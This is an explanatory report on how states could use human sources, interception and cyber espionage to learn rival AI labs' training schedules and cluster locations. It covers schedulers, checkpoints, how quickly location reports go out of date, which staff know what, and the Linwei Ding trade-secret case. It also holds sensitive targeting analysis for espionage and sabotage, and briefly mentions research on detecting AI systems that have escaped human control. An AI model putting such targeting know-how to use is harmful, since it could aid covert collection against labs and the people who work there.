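# Human Sources and Cyber Espionage on Rival AI Labs' Training Schedules and Cluster Locations

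## Training runs, computing clusters and secret intelligence

Espionage against artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories is the secret collection of information about how a company or state builds its AI systems. This information includes technical know-how that a rival could copy, and more mundane facts about what a laboratory is training, on which computers, and when it expects to finish. A government needs the mundane facts if it wants to know how close a rival is to a more capable system, or if it is considering sabotage or a military strike. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports a statement from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the American government, that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' models, research and people.

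### How a frontier model is made

The AI models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine how a model responds to an input. Developers set these numbers by giving the model examples and having computer chips adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. A training run is one continuous job of this sort, which uses a large number of chips and often lasts weeks or months. A frontier run is a training run that the developer hopes will produce a model at or beyond the best existing capability.

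The work goes in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, by Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which was pre-trained on 16,384 chips over 54 days.

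Next comes post-training. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers, such as correct mathematics or working code, and penalises bad ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. This makes an outsider's task harder, because the largest job on the largest machine may no longer be the most important.

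Before training a model for release, developers run many small experiments, which take up much of the money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research computing budgets went into the final training runs of released models, including both pre-training and post-training. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), and over roughly the following year it was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that the companies never released. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sample is small, the margins of error are wide, and the figures count money rather than calculations. Still, the same pattern appeared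 at companies of very different sizes, and it means that most of the research computing a lab pays for in a year goes to work other than the run that produces its next model.

Once a model is ready, the company runs it to answer users, which engineers call inference. Inference also needs AI chips, and models that reason at length before answering need more of them. Companies also use models internally, sometimes without releasing them, and the public knows particularly little about this internal use.

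### Clusters, schedulers and checkpoints

A cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. A data center is a building that may hold one or more clusters, and a cluster may run many jobs at once. The job scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which machines and when, and keeps a record of it.

Slurm, an open-source scheduler, is a good example. According to SchedMD, the company that maintains it, Slurm allocates machines to users for a period of time, starts and monitors work on those machines, and manages the queue of waiting jobs. An optional database can store the job history of several clusters in one place. Such records are the closest thing a lab has to a written timetable of its computing, though they are long and cluttered. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 training jobs in three months on the training platform of ByteDance, the Chinese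 company behind TikTok. They also describe a single job that ran for three months on 9,600 chips.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which a run can resume. Developers depend on checkpoints because large clusters break down often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of the operating records of a 504-chip cluster, cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on a system of 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. On a smaller cluster of 1,000 chips, Wan and colleagues recorded a single training run that started 28 times in ten days, sometimes after equipment faults and sometimes because engineers wanted to change the code.

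After each stop, the scheduler finds working machines, the machines load the latest checkpoint (often terabytes of data), and the job repeats whatever it had done since the last save. These need not be the original machines, so a developer with a copy of the checkpoint and a second suitable cluster can continue the run elsewhere. An idle cluster is therefore poor evidence that a run has ended, and losing a whole cluster does not necessarily end the run.

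One training run can also occupy several sites at once. *FoMoE* (2026), a paper on training across distant sites, notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 using connected data centers. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft has linked two large data centers roughly 700 miles apart so that they operate as one system. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how the company can shift pre-training, reinforcement learning and other work between linked sites as capacity allows.

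Results are weaker without such purpose-built links. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a single training run of a small model spread over three supercomputers, each with its own queue and scheduling rules. The model finished with a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a comparison model trained centrally (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Sites dropped out four times, but the run neither lost nor repeated any block of training data. This was a proof of concept at one small scale, and a frontier run may not work the same way.

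### Human, signals and cyber intelligence

Agencies sort intelligence by how they obtain it. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* lists six kinds, the oldest of which is human intelligence, or information from human sources. A human source is anyone who passes on information from direct or indirect access, knowingly or not, such as a recruited engineer or a supplier who talks too freely at a trade fair. The office notes that overt collectors such as military attachés and debriefers gather most human intelligence, although most people equate it with spying.

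Signals intelligence is what an agency learns by intercepting communications or other electronic signals, such as a call between a lab's managers and the company that rents them computers. Cyber espionage is secret entry into computer systems to read or copy information without damaging the systems. It is not listed separately among the six American kinds of intelligence. *Cyberespionage*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), says the term has no single, universal definition. It cites a description by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which treats hacking as one means of espionage alongside human agents. Unlike an interceptor, an intruder can read information that nobody has transmitted, such as a scheduler's history of jobs.

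Satellite imagery shows the outside of a site, including buildings, cooling equipment and construction work. Open sources are publicly available material, such as company announcements, planning documents and job advertisements. Both can help a great deal in finding a large data center, but they reveal far less about the work inside it, and analysts normally need a mixture of sources. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examined how far open sources could help with a related problem, detecting AI systems that had escaped human control, and found that this problem did not fall within any single kind of intelligence.

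Stealing model weights also differs from stealing a training timetable, even if one break-in could do both, because the thief gets a model they can run rather than only information about it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their example of a ladder of hostile acts between states has espionage on a developer's communications, devices and facilities on the lowest rung, and theft of weights one rung up, alongside covert attacks on training runs.

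### Which run, when and where

A government watching a rival lab wants to distinguish the frontier training run from experiments, routine updates and the computing used to serve users. It also wants to know when that run starts, pauses and is expected to finish, and which clusters it is using, since these may change from one month to the next.

An invented lab with three sites shows why a view from above does not settle these questions.

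| Site | Seen from above | Work in March | Work in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | The largest building, with the most cooling equipment | Answers users | Answers users |
| Middle | Half the size of North | Pre-trains the new model, together with South | Runs small experiments |
| South | Half the size of North; belongs to another company | Pre-trains the new model, together with Middle | Continues the same model with reinforcement learning |

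In satellite images, all three sites look busy in both months. An analyst who assumed that the largest building held the most important work would pick North and be wrong both times. An analyst with a good report from March would correctly pick Middle that month, but the same report would be misleading by May, even though nothing outside the building had changed. South would be hard to trace to the lab because the lab rents it, so property records would point to the landlord. Real companies have similar arrangements. SpaceX, which develops AI models itself, rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

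The people who plan the work know the missing facts, and their messages to one another and the lab's computer systems contain them. This explains the interest in human sources, interception and cyber espionage.

### What governments would do with the answers

Warning is the least demanding use of this intelligence. A government would like to learn some months ahead that a rival is about to have a much more capable system, so that it can adjust its own plans. It mainly needs to know which system is coming and when. An error of a few weeks does little harm, and the cluster's location hardly matters.

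If states agree to limit large training runs, governments could also use this intelligence to check whether others are complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China might do this. They would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centers, partly because hidden sites may be difficult to detect and partly because many sites can act as one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats ordinary intelligence work as a complement to technical checks. It rates financial and procurement intelligence highly, since even an illicit model on the scale of Llama 3.1 would cost roughly $441 million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also gives intelligence work a supporting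 role. It proposes using human sources because a data center involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, and some of them may talk.

Arms control provides a precedent. Treaties from SALT I to New START, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces, authorised each side to monitor the other by "national technical means" and forbade interference with that monitoring, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recounts. The precedent is limited, because that phrase usually refers to satellites and other remote sensors, and the treaties did not authorise either side to recruit the other's engineers.

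Export control enforcement has already produced a public claim about a rival lab's training run and the approximate location of its cluster. Arab News reported in February 2026 that, according to a senior American official, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from shipment to China. The official added that the chips were likely clustered at a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government had received the information, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

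The fourth use, choosing a target for sabotage or attack, needs the most exact answers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects aimed at it. They put espionage first, since a state must know what to target before it can do anything else. They also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centers that only serve consumers. In the invented lab, a strike on North would cut off the users but leave the new model untouched, and a strike on Middle in May would come too late.

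### The public record

Very little about this intelligence collection is public. As is typical, the public learned the government's conclusion in the DeepSeek case but not how the government reached it. Companies disclose slightly more about attempts against them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing before its stock-market listing, in which the company said that job applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more such attempts. The disclosure does not show whether anyone obtained a training schedule.

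Anyone assessing the subject from outside therefore has to reason from court cases, disclosed breaches, official statements and history, each of which is biased in its own way. Court cases involve people who were careless or unlucky enough to be charged, companies can disclose only the breaches they discover, and officials choose what to release and when. History offers fuller accounts, especially of nuclear programmes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that intelligence agencies could search for secret data centers, citing the discovery of undeclared nuclear facilities, including the suspected reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007 in Operation Outside the Box. The comparison fits data centers better than training runs, because a reactor stays in one place while a training run can resume elsewhere from a checkpoint.

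## What it takes to know which run matters and where it runs

A government can know that a rival lab has started a large training run without knowing whether the run matters, which machines it uses or when it will end. It can also learn any one of these facts without the others, so it helps to define them separately.

### Six separate facts

The table divides the knowledge into six parts. The last column gives an invented case of an outsider who knows that part and very little else.

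| Part | What it covers | How an outsider could know it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The lab is running or planning a large job | Every chip in a rented hall has been busy for three weeks |
| Purpose | What the lab wants from the job, such as a new flagship model, a trial for a later model or a batch of synthetic data | An engineer mentions "the new coding model" but gives no place or date |
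| Importance | How much the lab would lose if the job failed | Managers postpone other work for a project that they mention only by its code name |
| Location | Which clusters the job is using now | A technician sees which machines a job occupies, but its name is a string of numbers |
| Timing | When the job starts, pauses and should end | The marketing department books a launch for the first week of June |
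| Progress | How far the job has got and how good the results are | A manager complains that "the big run" is two weeks behind |

Public information about real runs has similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in the AI industry, lists the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4 as 95 days long, but gives no start date or site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says that OpenAI used more than one cluster for the later GPT-4.5, but this does not reveal the clusters' addresses.

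In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how inspectors could detect large-scale undeclared computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. A state could misreport what a known data center is doing, or it could use a hidden data center or many scattered chips. An agency knows where a misreported data center is but not what it is used for, while for a hidden one it may know from a human source what the lab is building but have no address. Baker and colleagues think human, cyber and signals intelligence could help with both problems, though they call its effectiveness unclear.

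### How labs divide their computing

A lab's computing divides most broadly into research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also has figures for three other companies, although those for Anthropic rely on press reports about its finances and are somewhat speculative. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a more recent figure from the company's stock-market filing.

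| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) |

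Final runs take only a small part of R&D spending on computing, and an even smaller part of total spending on computing. If we add Epoch AI's figure of $1.8 billion for OpenAI's inference in 2024 to Denain and Wu's estimate of its R&D spending, final runs took about 7% of the company's total spending on computing. Their share of the calculations was probably somewhat higher, because experiments waste more chip time on waiting, failed jobs and debugging. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one family of models, Hailuo. Without it, Denain and Wu calculate a share of about 12%, close to the figures for the other two companies.

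These estimates do not separate reinforcement learning from other uses of computing. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describe the labs as "laser focused" on giving reinforcement learning more computing, but an outsider cannot tell what fraction of a lab's chips it uses.

The totals are also growing so fast that old percentages may mislead. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An analyst who applies last year's percentages to Anthropic is using figures from when its budget was about a quarter of its present size.

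### Why size is a poor guide to importance

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. It also calculates that a lab with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time. GPT-4 was the leading model when OpenAI released it in 2023, but a run of that size could now be one experiment among many.

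Some experiments are also hard to distinguish from the final run. A large trial run, which developers often call a derisking run, may use the same machines and much of the same code. Someone who can see only that the cluster is busy can't tell the two apart.

Comparing runs between companies is no easier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if they are even roughly right, an analyst who ranked the two runs by size would have wrongly put Meta's first because it used about eleven times as many chip-hours.

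The length of a run is not a much better guide. In Epoch AI's data, LG's EXAONE 4.0 trained for 133 days and xAI's Grok 3 for 90, yet Grok 3 used about 130 times as many calculations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. But xAI, which Epoch AI now lists as SpaceXAI, probably had the least computing power of the five leading developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025. Outsiders can rank only the runs whose size they know or can estimate, and a more secretive lab may have done a larger one.

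Policy proposals that use the size of a training run as a proxy for danger have the same weakness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examines the institute's proposal to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². But a developer may be able to make a model much more capable without extra training by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

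Size still helps an analyst shorten the list of candidates. If a lab needs tens of thousands of chips for a pre-training run, the analyst can rule out a site that holds only a few hundred. Size is less useful for choosing among the remaining candidates, because that choice depends on how important the lab considers each job. The lab's priorities show up in decisions such as which job gets working machines first after a breakdown, and outsiders can't see those decisions.

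### Advances that need few chips

Even ruling out small sites is unsafe if the important work is a new method rather than a large run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher's paper on how governments could enforce a ban on some AI research, cites a finding that developers made around half of a set of important innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

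The finding comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who like Scher works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then used the original papers to estimate the number of calculations in each innovation's experiments and the capacity of the hardware. One of them is the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

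Barnett's findings do not show that half of all AI progress is invisible, because Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it transformed the field or saved a little memory. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at large and small scales. Barnett also studied only published successes, not failed attempts, and did not cover post-training or the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

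An idea that works on eight chips may not work on 100,000. Scher notes that many ideas look good in small experiments but scale poorly, so developers must test them on larger machines. Epoch AI cites this need as one reason experiments use most of the labs' computing. It also notes that labs with few chips have produced valuable methods, including two from DeepSeek that reduced the cost of training and running models.

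The hardware behind innovations is growing too, by a factor of about 2.1 a year in Barnett's data. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. That is easier to notice than eight H100s, but still only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

A decisive advance would therefore probably begin with small experiments that nobody outside the lab could see, followed by larger tests that look like any other experiment, and then a frontier run. Watching hardware gives no warning during the first stage. Someone who understands the idea could give a warning, but might not yet know whether the idea will scale. Knowing the location also helps little at that point, because the lab can repeat a small experiment on another machine, and its researchers would still know the method if the original machine were destroyed.

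### Runs without a single address

Even when a method reaches a frontier run, the run may be at more than one site. Some runs already span several clusters, and Epoch AI expects that developers may spread them over more when making them longer is no longer worthwhile. A report that correctly identifies one site could therefore miss most of the run.

Reinforcement learning makes training runs even harder to identify and locate. The model has to generate a great many answers before the developer can reward the good ones, and generating them is inference, the same kind of work as answering users. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* explains that inference does not need the large, centralised infrastructure that big pre-training runs do. A lab could in principle generate the answers in many buildings and send the results to a smaller group of machines that updates the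 model. From outside, much of the training would look like ordinary service to customers. GovAI warns that policymakers may learn less about the best models if labs use more inference during training.

AI labs often train their models in data centers that belong to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* shows that, as of 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Denain and Wu found that in China, MiniMax rents all of its R&D computing and Z.ai appears to rent most of it. A cloud provider with data centers in several countries could run a customer's job in any of them, subject to the contract and to export rules, so a lab's nationality is weak evidence of which country a run takes place in. A government that attacked a rented site could also hit a third country's territory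 and disrupt the work of unrelated customers.

Finally, a run that resumes from a checkpoint may do so on different machines, and some developers' tools already track the run separately from its machines. *From Detection to Recovery* describes software that keeps track of a training "session" and its saved progress, so that the session survives when the program on a particular machine stops. A lab using such a system would record a run as a continuing session with a changing list of machines. A useful location report would likewise need to list each cluster with a date and what it was doing then.

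### How quickly the facts go out of date

Suppose a run lasts 100 days. A human source learns of it on day 10, the report reaches the agency on day 25, and analysts corroborate it by day 55. The government then has 45 days before the run ends. If it had relied on the uncorroborated report, it would have had 75.

Information about the location goes out of date separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that the lab moves the job. The chance that the location is still right after three months is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Three months after day 10 is day 100, so by the end of the run the source's information about the site is almost as likely to be wrong as right. On day 55 the chance that it is right is about 72%, or higher if the corroboration includes a fresh look at the site.

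Real training runs vary around 100 days. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 104 for Mistral Large and 89 for Llama 3.1 405B. Wan and colleagues reported 54 days for the Llama run, but 89 is more plausible because the run's 30.84 million chip-hours would keep Meta's 16,384 chips busy for about 78 days.

Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. The newest model in its dataset dates from July 2025, so any statement about run lengths today involves some extrapolation. Epoch AI expects growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake a very long run. If past trends continue, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. A separate Epoch AI analysis uses a limit of one year, which frontier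 runs would reach around 2029.

The next table applies the same delays, and the same 20% monthly chance of a move, to runs of different lengths.

| Run | Length in days | Days left on day 55 | Chance that the day-10 location is right on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan (2023) | 48 | None; the run ended a week earlier | 75% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 90 | 35 | 55% |
| The example above | 100 | 45 | 51% |
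| EXAONE 4.0 (2025) | 133 | 78 | 40% |
| Epoch AI's estimated limit (8.6 months) | About 260 | About 205 | 16% |

Longer training runs give a government more time to check and use a report, but also give the lab more time to move the job. A short run, or a short stage of reinforcement learning, may end before anyone has corroborated the report.

The 20% figure is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance of a move each month were 5%, the location would have an 86% chance of still being right after three months. If it were 40%, that would fall to 22%. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, because a lab has more reason to move a job when it switches from pre-training to reinforcement learning than in the middle of either stage.

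If the run uses several sites, the report may become partly wrong. If there are three sites and the lab has an independent 20% chance of dropping each one every month, the chance that all three are still in use after three months is about 13%, and the chance that at least one is still in use is about 88%. One correct site may be enough for an agency that wants to know whether the run is continuing, but a government that wants to stop the run would need a nearly complete list. The lab might not drop sites independently, because one management decision could affect them all.

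A run's end date can change even if the run stays where it is. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips in the middle of a run. If the lab in the example doubled its chips on day 40 and the work went twice as fast, the remaining 60 days would shrink to 30. The run would end on day 70, leaving the government 15 days after corroboration instead of 45. Breakdowns and poor results make the run end later.

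Information about a run's existence and purpose usually stays current longer than information about its location. A report that a lab is training a new flagship model can still be useful as a warning after the job has changed sites twice, as long as the lab has not abandoned it. Information about progress goes out of date fastest, since a fault or a disappointing test can change the run's status within a day.

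Repeated reporting reduces the problem. If the source in the example observed the site every 30 days and each report took 15 days to arrive, the latest reported location would have an 89% chance of being right on arrival and a 72% chance just before the next report. These figures assume that the source keeps both the job and the means of communication. Losing either is a separate risk from the information going out of date.

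## What human sources know: staff, suppliers, defectors and whistleblowers

Only someone who still works at the lab or at a company that serves it can report monthly on a training run. Many people who disclose a lab's secrets have already left, speak only once, or don't realise they are disclosing anything. Any of them may tell a government a good deal about what the lab is building, but far fewer of them can say what it is running this week.

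### Kinds of human source

An agent in place keeps working inside the organisation they report on, while a defector leaves it and tells a rival what they know. A whistleblower discloses what they believe is wrongdoing, usually to managers, a regulator or the public. A leaker gives confidential information to the press, for whatever reason. An unwitting contact passes on information without knowing where it is going.

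| Kind of source | Usual motive | How long access lasts | How fresh the knowledge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in place | Political belief, money or a grievance | Until the person stops, changes jobs or gets caught | Days old at best, depending on how quickly the person can report |
| Defector | Opposition to the former state or employer, personal safety or a better position | Ends on departure | Ages from the last day at work |
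| Whistleblower | Exposing or stopping something the person thinks is wrong | Often ends soon after the disclosure | Current at first, but mostly limited to the alleged wrongdoing |
| Leaker to the press | Influencing a decision, embarrassing a colleague or informing the public | Can continue for years if nobody identifies the person | Hours to months old, depending on when the outlet publishes |
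| Unwitting contact | None, as far as the intelligence service is concerned | As long as the acquaintance or business relationship lasts | Often current, but fragmentary |

One person can belong to more than one of these groups over time. An engineer might complain internally, then talk to a journalist, and later take a job with a foreign competitor.

Among human sources, a defector's knowledge of schedules loses the most value through delay. If an engineer leaves on day 50 of a 100-day training run and describes the run to a rival government three weeks later, only 29 days remain. The engineer's knowledge of how the lab plans its work, what its code names mean and which clusters it can use will stay useful for longer. It may also help analysts understand reports from other people.

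Whistleblowers and leakers do not work for the foreign government that reads their disclosures, so it can't ask them follow-up questions. A safety researcher who objects to a new model may describe the model's capabilities in detail but never mention where the lab trained it. An unwitting contact is also hard to question closely without arousing suspicion. All five kinds of source can be mistaken, and an agent in place or a defector may be working for the other side.

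### Who would know about a training run

A lab divides its work, so few people need to know a training run's purpose, timing and location together. The next table lists what six groups would plausibly know, inferred from their jobs because nobody has published a survey of who knows what inside the frontier labs. In a small company, one person might do several of these jobs.

| Group | Purpose | Timing | Place | What they would probably not know |
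|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the model | What the model is for and how good it is so far | The planned stages and recent delays | Perhaps only a cluster's internal name | The address, and the plans of other teams |
| Infrastructure engineers | Sometimes only a project's code name | Exact starts, stops and breakdowns | Which machines the job occupies | Why managers gave the job priority |
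| Executives | What the company hopes to gain from it | Target dates and the planned launch | The main sites and rental contracts | Which machines the job is using today |
| Cloud provider's staff | Little beyond the customer's name | When the customer's contract begins and when its machines are busy | The exact building | Which model is training, and at what stage |
| Contractors | Very little, unless the work involves the lab's own computer systems | Dates of installation and maintenance | The building or system they service | Which jobs are running |
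| Chip suppliers | The general scale of the customer's plans | Delivery dates, often well before the chips enter service | The delivery address, or only the address of an intermediary | Whether the chips do training or inference |

Infrastructure engineers see the training timetable most directly because they work with the job scheduler. They may also recognise an important run without being told, because they see which job gets working machines first after a breakdown. But they could mistake an urgent test for the frontier run.

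Executives would know which training run the company cares about most, but their information about its progress may be a week old and simplified by the people who report to them. Finance staff see the bills for rented computing, and launch planners need a date before the model is announced.

A cloud provider's staff may learn about several labs. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former Google engineer states that Google leases part of its supercomputing data centers to other companies, which use them to train their own models. Someone who manages these machines could therefore know when a Google competitor is using a particular hall, though the competitor may keep the contents of the job secret.

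In the invented lab with three sites, a researcher might know that the new model will move to reinforcement learning in May but not that the work will be done at South. An employee of South's landlord might know that the lab has booked the whole building for May, without knowing why. An analyst with both reports could reasonably guess that the new model will be at South, but the lab might have booked the building for a large batch of experiments and sent the new model elsewhere.

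### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, is the engineer in the most fully documented public case of an insider taking secrets from an AI developer. He joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. According to his indictment, his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software, and about the AI models and applications they supported.

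On 21 May 2022 Ding began uploading copies of internal documents to a personal account. The Wire China, a business magazine whose reporter followed the trial, reports that he uploaded 129 files that day. He continued until the spring of 2023, transferring 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

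Over the same period, Ding was looking for a new career in China. In June 2022 Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing very large clusters. He presented it to investors in Beijing that November, while still a Google employee. According to The Wire China, he claimed on one slide to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips.

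Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed new uploads and questioned Ding, who was in China. He told them he was not planning to leave the company and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his past activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, more than 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

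#### Two different offences

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. A new indictment in February 2025 replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for each category of documents.

Under American law, a person commits theft of trade secrets by knowingly taking them for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, while knowing or intending that this will injure the owner. The theft is economic espionage if the thief knows or intends that it will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one. Stealing for a private Chinese company is therefore not automatically economic espionage. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of economic espionage.

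Ding argued before the trial that he could not have committed economic espionage because no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute does not require government involvement. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding knew or intended.

Neither offence requires that the information help a foreign military or intelligence service. A lab's training timetable might count as a trade secret, though the Ding case did not test this. The legal definition includes business plans that have economic value because they are secret and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

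#### The trial and its aftermath

At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that Ding had kept notes for his own career and had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. It also disputed that the documents were secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already disclosed part of the information.

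The indictment, by contrast, alleges that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to the subject. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because the defence spoke only of "many" of the documents. Even so, if the figure of 160,000 is roughly right, a large part of Google's workforce could have read some of the material that prosecutors presented as closely held.

The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure, and to his plans to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

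On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage and left the seven theft convictions in place. The evidence of Ding's interest in working with the Chinese state dated from autumn 2023, but the uploads behind the theft charges had ended that spring. At an earlier hearing, prosecutors had argued that a jury could trace the plan back to May 2022, and that Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

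Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He thought the evidence suggested at most that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government". According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling.

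On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the economic espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and three companies linked to that programme. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

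Ding is currently convicted of stealing trade secrets, but he has not been proven to be an agent of the Chinese state. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone, or that he opened them after uploading them to his account. If the government wins its appeal, his legal position will change, but that will not by itself show that Chinese officials received anything.

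#### What the documents would reveal about schedules

The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Two cover the design of Google's own AI chips and the machines that contain them, and another covers its machines built around other suppliers' chips. Two cover design documents for software that divides groups of chips among jobs, and the last two cover a custom networking component and its software. None mentions a list of current jobs, a calendar of training runs or a record of which sites they used.

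The software documents come closest to revealing training schedules. Google's Cluster Management System is a job scheduler. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes it as the "brain" of the data centers. A design document for such a system could explain how it ranks jobs and how many chips it can manage together, but a reader would need the system's records from a given day to learn which job ranked first that day.

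The documents might still have indirectly helped a government trying to follow Google's training runs. Analysts could have used them to estimate the largest job that Google's clusters could handle, or to interpret scheduler records obtained elsewhere.

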